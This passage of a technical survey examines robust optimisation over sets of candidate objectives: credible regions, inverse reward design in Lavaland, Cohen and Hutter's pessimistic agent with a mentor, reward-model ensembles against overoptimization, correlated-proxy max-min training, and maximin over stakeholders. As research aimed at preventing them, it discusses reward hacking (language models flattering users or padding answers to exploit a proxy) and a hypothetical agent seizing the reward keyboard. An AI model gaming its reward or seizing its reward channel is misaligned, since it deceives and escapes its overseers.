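The guarantee still holds when the system searches through many actions and picks the best, because once the data are fixed, the choice is fixed too and only the objective is uncertain. But the guarantee depends on the posterior being right. If the posterior is too optimistic about some actions, a search will tend to find them, so a designer may want a wider margin.

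The advantage of a full credible region is that, with 95% probability, none of the actions the system accepts, now or later, will do harm. With the smaller set, each decision has its own 5% risk, and these risks add up if the system makes many different decisions without learning anything new. But $k=2.81$ keeps the total risk below 5% over 20 decisions. With ten features, the credible region's $k=4.28$ would be needed only after more than 5,000 decisions.

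Real posteriors may not be normal. Gupta also uses a bound that requires only the mean and the covariance. With $k=\sqrt{19}\approx 4.36$, every fixed action has its 95% guarantee, whatever the shape of the posterior or the number of features. With 11 or more features, this margin is smaller than that of the credible region for a normal posterior.

### Fitting the set to the plan

Russel and Petrik, in *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019), found the same excess in planning problems where the rewards are known but the transition probabilities (the chances that an action leads to each possible next state) are not. The usual method builds a 95% region for these probabilities and plans for the worst case in it. This protects the estimate for every policy and every possible valuation of the next states, but the designer needs that protection only for the policy the system will carry out and the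 values the planner computed for it.

If these values were known in advance, the planner could calculate, for each state and action, how low the average value of the next state might plausibly be. The set would then only have to contain one list of transition probabilities that gives a figure at least that low. But the values and the set depend on each other, so Russel and Petrik's algorithm, RSVF, starts with a guess at the values, builds the smallest set that is safe for that guess, and solves the planning problem with it. If the set is not safe for the resulting values, RSVF adds them to its list, builds a set that is safe for everything on the list, and solves the problem again. After 100 rounds, it stops and uses credible regions instead.

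The preprint of *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) includes a test with a single action and five possible next states, worth 1 to 5. Each method had to give an estimate that would be too high at most 5% of the time. Over 200 simulated data sets, the estimates from credible regions were never too high, so they were lower than necessary. RSVF's estimates were too high 5% of the time, the maximum allowed.

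RSVF also gave clearly better guarantees than credible regions in RiverSwim, a standard test problem, and in a problem about controlling an invasive species. For the invasive species problem, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018) reported bounds almost twice as tight. Tightness here means how close the guaranteed return comes to the best return possible under the true probabilities. RSVF's higher guarantees help someone decide whether to deploy a policy, but they don't show how much the policy itself improves.

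In both of these larger problems, none of the robust methods ever overestimated the return, so even RSVF was too conservative. Russel and Petrik blame this partly on the way the method combines separate guarantees for each state and action. With 20 states and two actions, it needs 99.875% confidence in each guarantee to have 95% confidence in all of them together. They also blame the independent choice of the worst case for each state and action, which lets the adversary combine bad outcomes that would rarely occur together.

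The shape of a set matters as well as its size. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, proved that the loss from planning with a set depends on its width in the direction in which the values change. They therefore widen the set where the values hardly differ and narrow it where they differ a lot. In one of their examples, the reshaped set gave a much better guarantee than the standard one, although both had about the same volume.

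### What carries over to rewards

Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transition probabilities because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, so the designer doesn't need a separate guarantee at each state. The designer can draw rewards from the posterior, score the policy under each one, and find the score it beats in 95% of cases. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies this method to regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. It calculates the regret under each sampled reward and then bounds a high quantile of the results. This bound replaces an earlier worst-case bound that ignored which rewards were likely given the demonstrations.

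Checking a policy this way is simple, but Javed and colleagues point out that finding the policy with the best quantile is NP-hard in general. They also object that a quantile ignores everything beyond it. A policy with a 4% chance of a catastrophe looks the same at the 95% level as one with a 4% chance of a small loss. The credible region in the desk example has the same fault. This fault is one reason both they and Brown and colleagues use the average over the tail instead. For a normal posterior, the average over the worst 5% is $m\cdot x-2.06\sqrt{x^\top S\,x}$. This has the same form as the worst case over an ellipsoid, but the margin doesn't grow with the number of features.

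Gupta's result about the smallest set is harder to carry over because it assumes that the posterior narrows around the truth as data accumulate. A posterior over rewards may never do so, because more data from the same environment cannot distinguish between the rewards in a feasible set. The posterior keeps the width the prior gave it in the directions that the data do not constrain, so the designer's guarantee is a statement about the prior.

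### A written reward as evidence

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work on robots that meet unexpected lava, this leftover width keeps the robot safe. They treat the reward function the engineer wrote as evidence about the right reward. An engineer typically chooses a reward because a robot that follows it would behave well in the environment she has in mind. The reward is therefore good evidence about how she wants the robot to behave in that environment, but poor evidence about anything that doesn't occur there.

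Let $\tilde\phi(v)$ be the average features that a robot collects in the training environment if it follows the reward $v$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that an engineer whose true weights are $w$ writes the reward $\tilde w$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\eta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)}$, where $\eta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\ \propto\ P(w)\ \frac{e^{\,\eta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)}}{\int e^{\,\eta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi(v)}\,dv}$$

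The integral runs over all the rewards she could have written. Without it, the posterior would favour any $w$ under which all behaviour scores well, even though such a $w$ doesn't explain why she chose this reward over the others.

If the training map has no lava, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi(v)$ is zero for every $v$. The weight on lava then drops out of the fraction, so its posterior is the same as its prior, whether she wrote zero or a large number for lava. The weights on grass and dirt do affect training behaviour, so the posterior narrows in those directions. In terms of the ellipsoid, a route over lava has a large $x^\top S\,x$ and little or no expected gain to offset it.

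The integral takes a lot of computation because each reward in it requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One replaces the integral with a sum over a sample of rewards. The other treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations. The robot computes how it would behave in training, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen an expert behave that way $\eta$ times.

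Their robot plans for the worst of a finite number of rewards drawn from the posterior, not the worst in a credible region with a stated share of the probability, so the number of draws controls how cautious it is. If a group of objectives has a total probability of 1%, a sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 500 has a 99% chance. Drawing more samples usually makes a calculation more accurate, but here it also makes the robot more pessimistic, without limit if the prior has no worst reward. A designer who fixed the share of the probability instead could add samples without changing how cautious the robot is meant to be.

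### The Lavaland tests

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They counted how often the robot's route touched lava and compared their robot with one that took the written reward literally.

In two of the four versions, the robot could recognize each type of terrain directly. One of these added lava that the reward didn't mention. The other modelled reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but at test time one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that followed a reward based on the second sensor would head for the lava. The posterior gave equal probability to rewards based on either sensor, so the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

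In the other two versions, which were closer to real conditions, the robot did not receive terrain labels. It saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The engineer wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava could exist. When she fitted her reward directly to 1,000 examples of the raw numbers, the results were much like those of the simpler versions, and the cautious robot largely avoided the lava.

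Every method did much worse when she first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and then attached rewards to the labels. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had to give lava cells one of the other labels, and on most maps it was fairly likely to label at least one of them a target. The cautious robot's inference was also harder, because it considered rewards that were linear in the raw numbers, but the behaviour it had to explain came from a reward based on labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers.

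Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot "also avoids potentially good things, like a giant pot of gold". This is unavoidable under their formula. Gold that never appeared in training has exactly the same posterior as lava that never appeared in training, so no parameter setting can make the robot approach the gold and avoid the lava. That requires more evidence, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the main remedy.

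The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the right reward. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would describe what the engineer wants, and every candidate in the posterior would be wrong. The model of the engineer allows for random mistakes in writing the reward but not for systematic bias, so such a bias could concentrate the posterior on wrong rewards.

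### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent hands control to a mentor when it expects the mentor to do much better than its own worst case. It uses a credible region in the strict sense, with $\beta$ as the share of probability the region must cover. The region contains world-models that also predict reward, so it covers uncertainty about both the consequences of actions and their value.

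Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $\mu$ be the true world-model and $E$ some event, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The agent's models include $\mu_E$, which makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, every observation is equally likely under both models, so the evidence cannot make $\mu_E$ less probable relative to $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ therefore stays in the region, and any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, lets the mentor decide.

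Write $p_E$ for the probability that the agent gives the twin at the start. Cohen and Hutter's bound then amounts to

$$P(\text{the agent is ever the first to cause } E)\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta}{p_E}$$

Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or even think of it. The designers only need to know roughly how complex it is, because more complex events have less probable twins. But they may have to set $\beta$ very close to 1. If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, the bound guarantees nothing at $\beta=0.95$, and limiting the risk of failure to 1% requires $\beta=0.99999999$.

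Cohen and Hutter point out that a period under the mentor's control would help, since by the end of it the agent would give the truth a much higher probability. But the twin's probability would rise in the same proportion. If the twin is a thousand times less probable than the truth, its probability can never exceed one in a thousand while $E$ has not happened, and a 1% risk still requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999.

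The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. The first successful treatment of a disease is also unprecedented, so the agent also considers a model in which it turns out badly. The mentor can remove this obstacle by acting first, which gives the agent a precedent. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't protect against a catastrophe that the mentor causes.

Despite its pessimism, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, because its models are tested against what actually happens. A model that keeps making wrong predictions about the agent's usual behaviour loses probability and drops out of the region. Cohen and Hutter prove that the remaining models' predictions about the consequences of that behaviour converge to the truth, so its worst-case value approaches its true value. The models' predictions can still differ about what would happen if the agent did something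 new, so the agent remains pessimistic about new behaviour.

This depends on the agent receiving rewards as it acts. A robot that never learns whether its owner liked the result can't rule out candidate objectives in this way, so the performance result doesn't carry over to a set of objectives without such feedback. The safety theorem also doesn't ensure that the reward signal reflects what people want. Cohen and Hutter offer an informal argument about one way this could go wrong. An agent might have one model in which its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and another in which it depends on the numbers someone types at a certain keyboard. If the agent considers only the second model, it will expect a high reward from seizing the keyboard. If the credible region contains both models, the worst case for seizing the keyboard is no better than the first model's prediction, which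 is a low reward because the operators would be very dissatisfied.

The theorems assume that the true world-model and the mentor's policy are among those the agent considers. Actual rewards must always stay above some small positive number, so that a predicted reward of zero is worse than anything the agent experiences. The agent's models must also include the gloomy twins, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every model that can run within certain limits of time and memory. They don't assume that mistakes are reversible or that the agent ever sees the same situation twice. The drawbacks are that the performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor, and that nobody could compute the agent's choices except with a very simple class of models.

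Opinions differ on whether such an agent would be useful, even among its inventors. In the paper's appendix, they argue that people often overlook patterns that are 99% certain to be real given what they have seen, and that an agent with $\beta=0.99$ would exploit those patterns and so surpass a human mentor. Cohen is more doubtful in a forum post about the agent, where he writes that it is unclear how useful it would be at a level of pessimism where people could be confident of its safety, and that it might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah, who writes a newsletter on AI alignment, replied that the agent might end up always deferring to its mentor.

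The two positions are compatible because they concern different values of $\beta$. The argument for usefulness assumes $\beta=0.99$, while the theorem, with the one-in-a-million twin, needs a value within a hundred-millionth of 1. Cohen thinks much lower values would stop the agent from seizing the keyboard, since the model in which operators' satisfaction counts is plausible. That may well be right for dangers the agent already considers likely. But when only an improbable model predicts a danger, the designer has to choose between a region wide enough to include that model and an agent willing to try new things.

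## Ensembles of reward models and neighbourhoods of a proxy reward

A credible region needs a posterior over objectives, and the reward models that developers use to train language models don't provide one. A reward model gives each answer a single score, whether the answer resembles thousands in its training data or none. Developers who want a candidate set have to build it around the reward model, either by training several models on the same task or by including every reward close enough to the one they have.

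### Training against a learned reward

In RLHF, the reward model $r$ usually rests on an assumption named after Bradley and Terry, that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

so a lead of one point means a preference 73% of the time. Training adjusts $r$ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The language model $\pi$ then learns to maximize

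$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. A simpler method, best-of-$n$, leaves the language model as it is, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The learned reward is a proxy, so a search for high scores finds answers it overrates as well as good ones. Hahami and colleagues attribute the standard evidence for this to Leo Gao and two co-authors, who in 2023 used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The proxy's score and the gold score diverged as training went on. Language models trained too far on a proxy flatter the user or pad their answers.

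A single inaccurate score can cause training to penalize a good answer. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the language model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer is weighted by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's mean. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 to a concise, useful answer and mistakenly gives 20 to a long one full of bold type and buzzwords, which raises the mean to 9. The useful answer's weight is then −0.15 and the long one's is +1.66, so training makes the useful answer less likely.

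### Three ways to combine an ensemble

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points. If they make different mistakes, an answer that fools one member should get a lower score from another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to turn the members' scores into one: the mean $\hat\mu$, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, $\hat\mu-\lambda\hat\sigma^2$. Suppose ten members score two answers:

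| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½ × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padded | eight give 4, two give −1 | 3 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Plain | all give 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean favours the padded answer, and the other two rules favour the plain one.

The minimum here is stricter than maximin over whole policies because it is taken separately for each answer, so a different ensemble member can give the lowest score each time. The same is true of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' step-by-step worst case.

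The arbitrary zero is a problem here too. Only differences between scores enter the Bradley–Terry formula, so adding a constant to all of a member's scores doesn't change its predicted preferences. If one member's scores all ran ten points low, it would supply every minimum, and the other nine would have no influence. The remedy is an extra training term that keeps every member's scores centred on zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a benchmark of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, calls this term crucial and often overlooked.

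Hahami and colleagues show that their formula linking the minimum and the mean, $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, also covers the variance rule. (This $\beta$ need not equal the one in the training objective.) Expanding the formula gives

$$\hat\mu-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\dots$$

and the later terms vanish if the scores follow a normal distribution. The variance rule is then exactly right, with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

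The padded answer's scores are far from normally distributed. At $\beta=1$ the full formula gives 0.58 and the variance rule 0.78, which is close enough. At $\beta=0.5$ the full formula gives −0.20, but the variance rule gives −1.44, lower than any member's score. A variance penalty can therefore be more pessimistic than the worst case. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles because the later terms are even harder to estimate than the variance. With five members, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

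### Many members with the same mistakes

Coste and colleagues also used a gold reward model as the standard. In the best-of-$n$ tests, they generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and saw no overoptimization with the minimum or the variance rule. They did see it with the mean when 25% of the preference labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. Both rules matched or beat a single reward model at every strength of that penalty.

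Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They compared ensembles whose members shared a pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed for reward training with ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately. With a larger model as the judge, separate pretraining gave clearly better answers in best-of-$n$ and a better trade-off between quality and distance from the reference policy. Reward hacking still persisted, because all members made some of the same mistakes. A year earlier, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had got negative results from ensembles and suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause.

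To see why extra members don't help, write the score from member $i$ as

$$R_i(y)=u^*(y)+c(y)+e_i(y)$$

where $u^*$ is the right objective, $c$ is an error common to all members and $e_i$ is the member's own error. Averaging shrinks the $e_i$ and leaves $c$ untouched. The minimum also contains the whole of $c$. The variance depends only on the $e_i$, so it gives no warning about $c$ at all. Add to the table a flattering answer that is really worth −1 but gets 5 from all ten members, perhaps because the raters whose choices they all learned from enjoyed flattery. All three rules choose it.

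If the total errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, the mean of $K$ members is only as accurate as the mean of

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho=0.5$, ten members are worth 1.8, and no number of members is worth more than 2.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a shared error is harmless if it raises the score of every answer to a prompt equally, because it doesn't change which answer wins. If the error varies from answer to answer, a search can exploit it however many models are in the ensemble. The paper also cites a result that how often all the models fail together cannot be determined from correlations between pairs of them, so even a measured $\rho$ can be misleading.

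An ensemble can therefore contain many candidate objectives and still leave out the right one. Highly correlated members rarely block every action, but they also give weaker protection. An ensemble can also be too conservative and still protect poorly. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum of the members' rewards sometimes did worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

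### Measuring the members' uncertainty

Training ten large reward models is expensive, so developers often vary only a small part of one model. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to do this. The first is an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, and the second is an ensemble of eight sets of lightweight adjustments to all the language model's layers. The third runs one model 20 times with random parts switched off, and the fourth applies Bayesian methods to a single final layer. The base models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the two more expensive methods were tested only up to 4 billion.

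Each method gives a score and an interval around it. The benchmark counts a comparison as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap, then rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for methods that leave that model frozen, which did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

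This advice may conflict with what Eisenstein and colleagues found. Starting every member from the same well-trained reward model makes each one more accurate, but the members probably then share many of the same mistakes. *RewardUQ* can't resolve this, because it scores the methods on a fixed set of answers and deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning. An interval that is reliable for ordinary answers may be unreliable for the answers a search finds.

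Pan and colleagues avoid ensembles because of the computation they require. Instead, they use a single reward model that predicts a range for each score. They calibrate the width of the range on a separate set of examples and give answers with wide ranges less influence on training. They report less reward hacking on three data sets. The calibrated range provably contains the true reward with a chosen probability, provided that new answers resemble the calibration examples. But Pan and colleagues point out that a language model in training drifts towards answers unlike those the reward model has seen.

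### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

A designer can avoid depending on a handful of trained models by defining the set mathematically. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed measuring a proxy's quality by its correlation with the true reward over the situations a reference policy visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng's *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses this measure to define a candidate set and solves for the worst case exactly.

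Let $P$ be the proxy reward, shifted and scaled so that under the reference policy it has mean 0 and variance 1. For a chosen correlation $r$, the set contains every reward $R$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R^2]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R\,P]=r$$

where the averages run over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The first condition scores the reference policy at zero under every candidate, so the rule is relative to a baseline. The second gives all candidates a common scale.

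Liu, Sun and Zheng find the worst case with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter route follows the geometry in their proof of optimality. Let $L(s,a)$ be the number of times as often that a new policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ as the reference policy does. The value of $\pi$ under $R$ is then $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L\,R]$. Split both factors into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder:

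$$L=1+p\,P+D,\qquad R=r\,P+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

Here $p$ is the average proxy reward of $\pi$. The remainders $D$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and no correlation with $P$, and $Z$ has variance 1 but is otherwise free. Multiplying out gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L\,R]=r\,p+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[D\,Z]$$

An adversary who wants this to be low chooses the $Z$ that points directly against $D$. The last average then equals minus the standard deviation of $D$, which is $\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the variance of $L$ and measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy. The worst case is therefore

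$$r\,p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$$

The first term is the proxy reward, scaled down to reflect how much the designer trusts it. The second is a penalty for changes in behaviour that the proxy reward doesn't account for.

Suppose a language model writes four kinds of answer equally often, and the proxy scores A and B at +1 and C and D at −1. A policy that writes only A has $p=1$ and $\chi^2=3$. A policy that writes A and B equally often also has $p=1$, but its $\chi^2$ is 1, so its penalty is zero. At $r=0.4$, the worst case is −0.90 for writing only A and +0.40 for the mixture. The mixture does better because a candidate reward can shift all the value from A to B, but it cannot lower their average without violating the required correlation with the proxy.

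The formula covers only behaviour that the reference policy shows at least sometimes. The conditions don't constrain the reward for an action that policy never takes, so the adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low, and an exact optimizer would never take the action.

### What happens as the correlation falls

At $r=1$ the penalty disappears and the system maximizes the proxy. As $r$ falls to 0, the proxy term shrinks to zero, leaving only the penalty. The reference policy scores 0 for every $r$, and at $r=0$ no policy can score higher, so the formula makes the status quo optimal.

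(Strictly, the sets for different values of $r$ don't overlap, because each requires an exact correlation. But if a policy has a positive proxy reward, its worst case over all correlations of at least $r$ occurs at $r$ itself. Lowering $r$ therefore has the same effect as enlarging the set.)

For values in between, rearranging the formula gives a test. A policy with a positive proxy reward is sure to beat the reference policy exactly when

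$$\left(\frac{p}{\chi}\right)^2+r^2>1$$

The ratio $p/\chi$ is the correlation between the proxy and the policy's changes in behaviour. It has to exceed 0.44 at $r=0.9$, 0.92 at $r=0.4$ and 0.995 at $r=0.1$. So when the designer trusts the proxy less, which means a lower $r$, the system's changes in behaviour have to be more nearly proportional to the proxy.

The mixture of A and B passes this test for every $r$ above zero because its ratio is 1. A small $r$ therefore makes the guaranteed gain tiny but does not necessarily make the system inactive. In a task with many steps, such exact shifts may be impossible because each action also changes which states come next. If the best attainable ratio is 0.9, the reference policy becomes optimal once $r$ falls below 0.44.

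### Tests in five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their max-min training with ORPO, which Laidlaw and colleagues developed. ORPO also maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy, but its penalty uses all of $\chi$, including the part that follows the proxy.

In the traffic task the proxy rewards speed where the true reward counts commuting time. In the pandemic task it ignores political costs. The others concern blood glucose control, a tomato-watering robot that gets a bonus for standing at a sprinkler, and a language model whose proxy comes from a reward model with 70 million parameters and whose "true" reward comes from one with 8 billion. The table gives the true reward, which training never used:

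| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min (chosen $r$) | Max-min at $r=0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 (0.3) | −1,428 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 (0.7) | −18.5 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 (0.9) | −169.3 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 (0.4) | 0.13 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 (0.4) | not reported |

Max-min training improved on the reference policy in all five tasks, while ORPO did better in three but did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic task. The comparison somewhat favours ORPO because its penalty strength was chosen using the true reward. In the language-model task, an ensemble in the style of Eisenstein and colleagues got the highest proxy score of the three methods but the smallest gain in true reward, 16.12.

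The advantage of max-min training was much larger in the worst case. In traffic, its policy scored −268 and ORPO's scored about −19,600. In the language-model task, the scores were −0.10 and −1.84. But the reference policy scores exactly 0 by the same formula, so max-min training did worse than the reference policy on the worst-case score it was supposed to maximize. An exact optimizer would have scored at least 0, because it could have kept the reference policy.

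Part of the difficulty is that $\chi^2$ can become very large. If the reference policy does something once in a million steps and the new policy does it once in a hundred, that alone adds about 100 to $\chi^2$. The system has to estimate the ratio of these frequencies with a neural network, which gets very few examples of rare behaviour to train on. Training this network more thoroughly improved ORPO's worst case too.

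The last column of the table is further evidence of a training problem. Liu, Sun and Zheng attribute the poor results at small $r$ to excessive conservatism. But the formula predicts that a policy at small $r$ will stay near the reference policy, and such a policy would have scored about as well as the reference policy. The trained policies scored far worse, and their worst-case scores were also negative.

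Liu, Sun and Zheng didn't know the right $r$, so they trained policies at several values and generally kept the policy with the best worst case, measuring each against the set for its own $r$. This is a doubtful way to choose a set, because a good worst case shows that the set is easy to satisfy, not that it contains the true reward. As a rule of thumb, they suggest moderate values of $r$, around 0.3 to 0.4.

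Their proposal to estimate $r$ from data is better founded. People would label a sample of the reference policy's behaviour with the true reward, and the designer would set $r$ to the lower end of a confidence interval for the correlation. With 100 labels and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63, so $r$ would be 0.34. Another proposal is to minimize the largest regret over all plausible values of $r$.

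### Limiting the set to known features

The correlation set allows any function of states and actions, even an implausible one. To reduce over-conservatism, Liu, Sun and Zheng also tried a smaller set, in which every reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy's features were speed, acceleration and the distance between cars.

Policies trained on this smaller set had positive worst cases within it (0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic), so they would beat the reference policy under any true reward of that form. ORPO's worst cases in the same sets were −0.69 and −2.41. Fixing the signs of the weights probably contributed, as it did for the learner that could surpass its demonstrator when the good features were specified.

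The true rewards did not have that form, because they included commuting time and political costs. When the evaluation used the features of the true reward, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The restriction had achieved its guarantee by excluding the right objective. Even so, the true rewards were −675 in traffic and −9.9 in the pandemic, both better than with the full set.

The worst-case weights are also easy to interpret, so a designer can see which feature a policy is most vulnerable on and correct the proxy. But the designer needs suitable features to start with. Liu, Sun and Zheng did not use the method on the glucose task, where choosing among the many health measures takes medical knowledge, or on the tomato task, where the reward doesn't break down neatly into features.

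### Sets implied by ordinary training settings

Some developers choose a candidate set without meaning to. To encourage exploration, many reinforcement-learning algorithms add a bonus of $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that maximizing reward plus this bonus is equivalent to maximizing the worst case over a particular set of rewards.

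For a single choice among several actions, one version of the set contains every reward $\tilde r$ for which the average of $e^{(r-\tilde r)/\alpha}$ over the actions is at most 1. The adversary can lower the reward for one action only by raising others. Eysenbach and Levine use an example with two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. At $\alpha=1$, always taking the better action guarantees 1.31, because the adversary can lower its reward by 0.69. The entropy bonus makes the system take the better action 73% of the time, which guarantees 1.62. The worst-case reward is then 1.62 for both actions, so the system has no reason to change the mixture.

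Raising $\alpha$ enlarges the set and pushes the system towards choosing at random. This makes random action the system's fallback, which may be a poor one for a robot near a staircase. Many programs adjust $\alpha$ automatically to keep the entropy at a target level, so a default setting may determine the set. In four simulated control tasks, Eysenbach and Levine found that training with the entropy bonus preserved performance when an adversary picked the reward from the set, while ordinary training did not. Since the set came from their own theorem, the test gives little evidence about the mistakes people actually make in writing rewards.

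The KL penalty in language-model training works in the same way, with the reference policy in place of random choice. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* gives the worst-case change explicitly. In terms of the training objective's $\beta$, the adversary lowers the reward for each answer by

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

so it takes most from the answers that training has made much more common, and it raises the reward for those that have become rarer.

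A developer can use this to check how large an overestimate a given $\beta$ protects against. If the reference policy writes an answer once in 1,000 times, the reduction can never exceed $\beta\log 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the implied set therefore allows for an overestimate of at most 0.7 points on that answer. In Pan and colleagues' example, the long answer scored 12 points more than the useful one. Allowing for an error that large would require a $\beta$ of at least 1.7. With $\beta=1.7$, a genuine one-point advantage multiplies the ratio of an answer's probability to its rival's by only about 1.8, compared with 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

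## Lists of stakeholders: maximin over people's utilities

In a plural set, the candidate objectives are the utilities of different people or groups, whereas the members of an ensemble are competing estimates of a single reward. Maximin resolves conflicts between these utilities by choosing the policy under which the worst-off person or group does best.

### The egalitarian case

The best-known argument for this priority comes from the philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, his difference principle permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls derives it from a choice behind a "veil of ignorance", where people know how the world works but not who they will be. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Arrow (1973) finds two reasons for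 maximin in this argument. The first is that a whole life is at stake, so the chooser should be very averse to risk. The second is that the probabilities of becoming one person or another are too ill defined to use.

Arrow doubts the first reason. William Vickrey and Harsanyi imagined the same choice before Rawls. They measured utility by the risks people accept, so their utilities already include any aversion to risk, and if the chooser has an equal chance of being each of $n$ people, the best society is the one with the highest average utility.

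Harsanyi also has an argument that doesn't need the veil, his 1955 theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates for RLHF. If individuals and society both obey the axioms of expected utility, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities. Maximin breaks one of the axioms. If one policy gives two people 1 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 1, maximin ranks the two policies equally but ranks a coin toss between them higher, because the toss gives each person an expected ½. An expected-utility maximizer can't prefer a mixture of two equally good options to both of them. An egalitarian can answer that the coin toss is fairer.

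Chakraborty and colleagues take their version of maximin from Amartya Sen's book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. Plain maximin is flawed because it ranks utilities of 1, 9, 9 and 1, 2, 2 equally. Sen's refinement, leximin, compares the worst-off first and, if they tie, the second worst-off, and so on. It therefore ranks 1, 9, 9 higher. Leximin also breaks ties that a plain worst-case optimizer can't, so a policy that helps somebody and harms nobody ranks above shutting down.

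*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) gives a formula of this kind that a training algorithm can optimize. Sort the utilities from lowest to highest, write $u_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th, and maximize

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha^i\,u_{(i)}$$

With a small positive $\alpha$, the worst-off person counts most. How small $\alpha$ has to be depends on the utilities. For example, leximin ranks utilities of (2, 2, 2) above (1, 100, 100). The formula gives the same ranking at $\alpha=0.005$ but the opposite ranking at $\alpha=0.1$.

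### Harsanyi's objection and the replies

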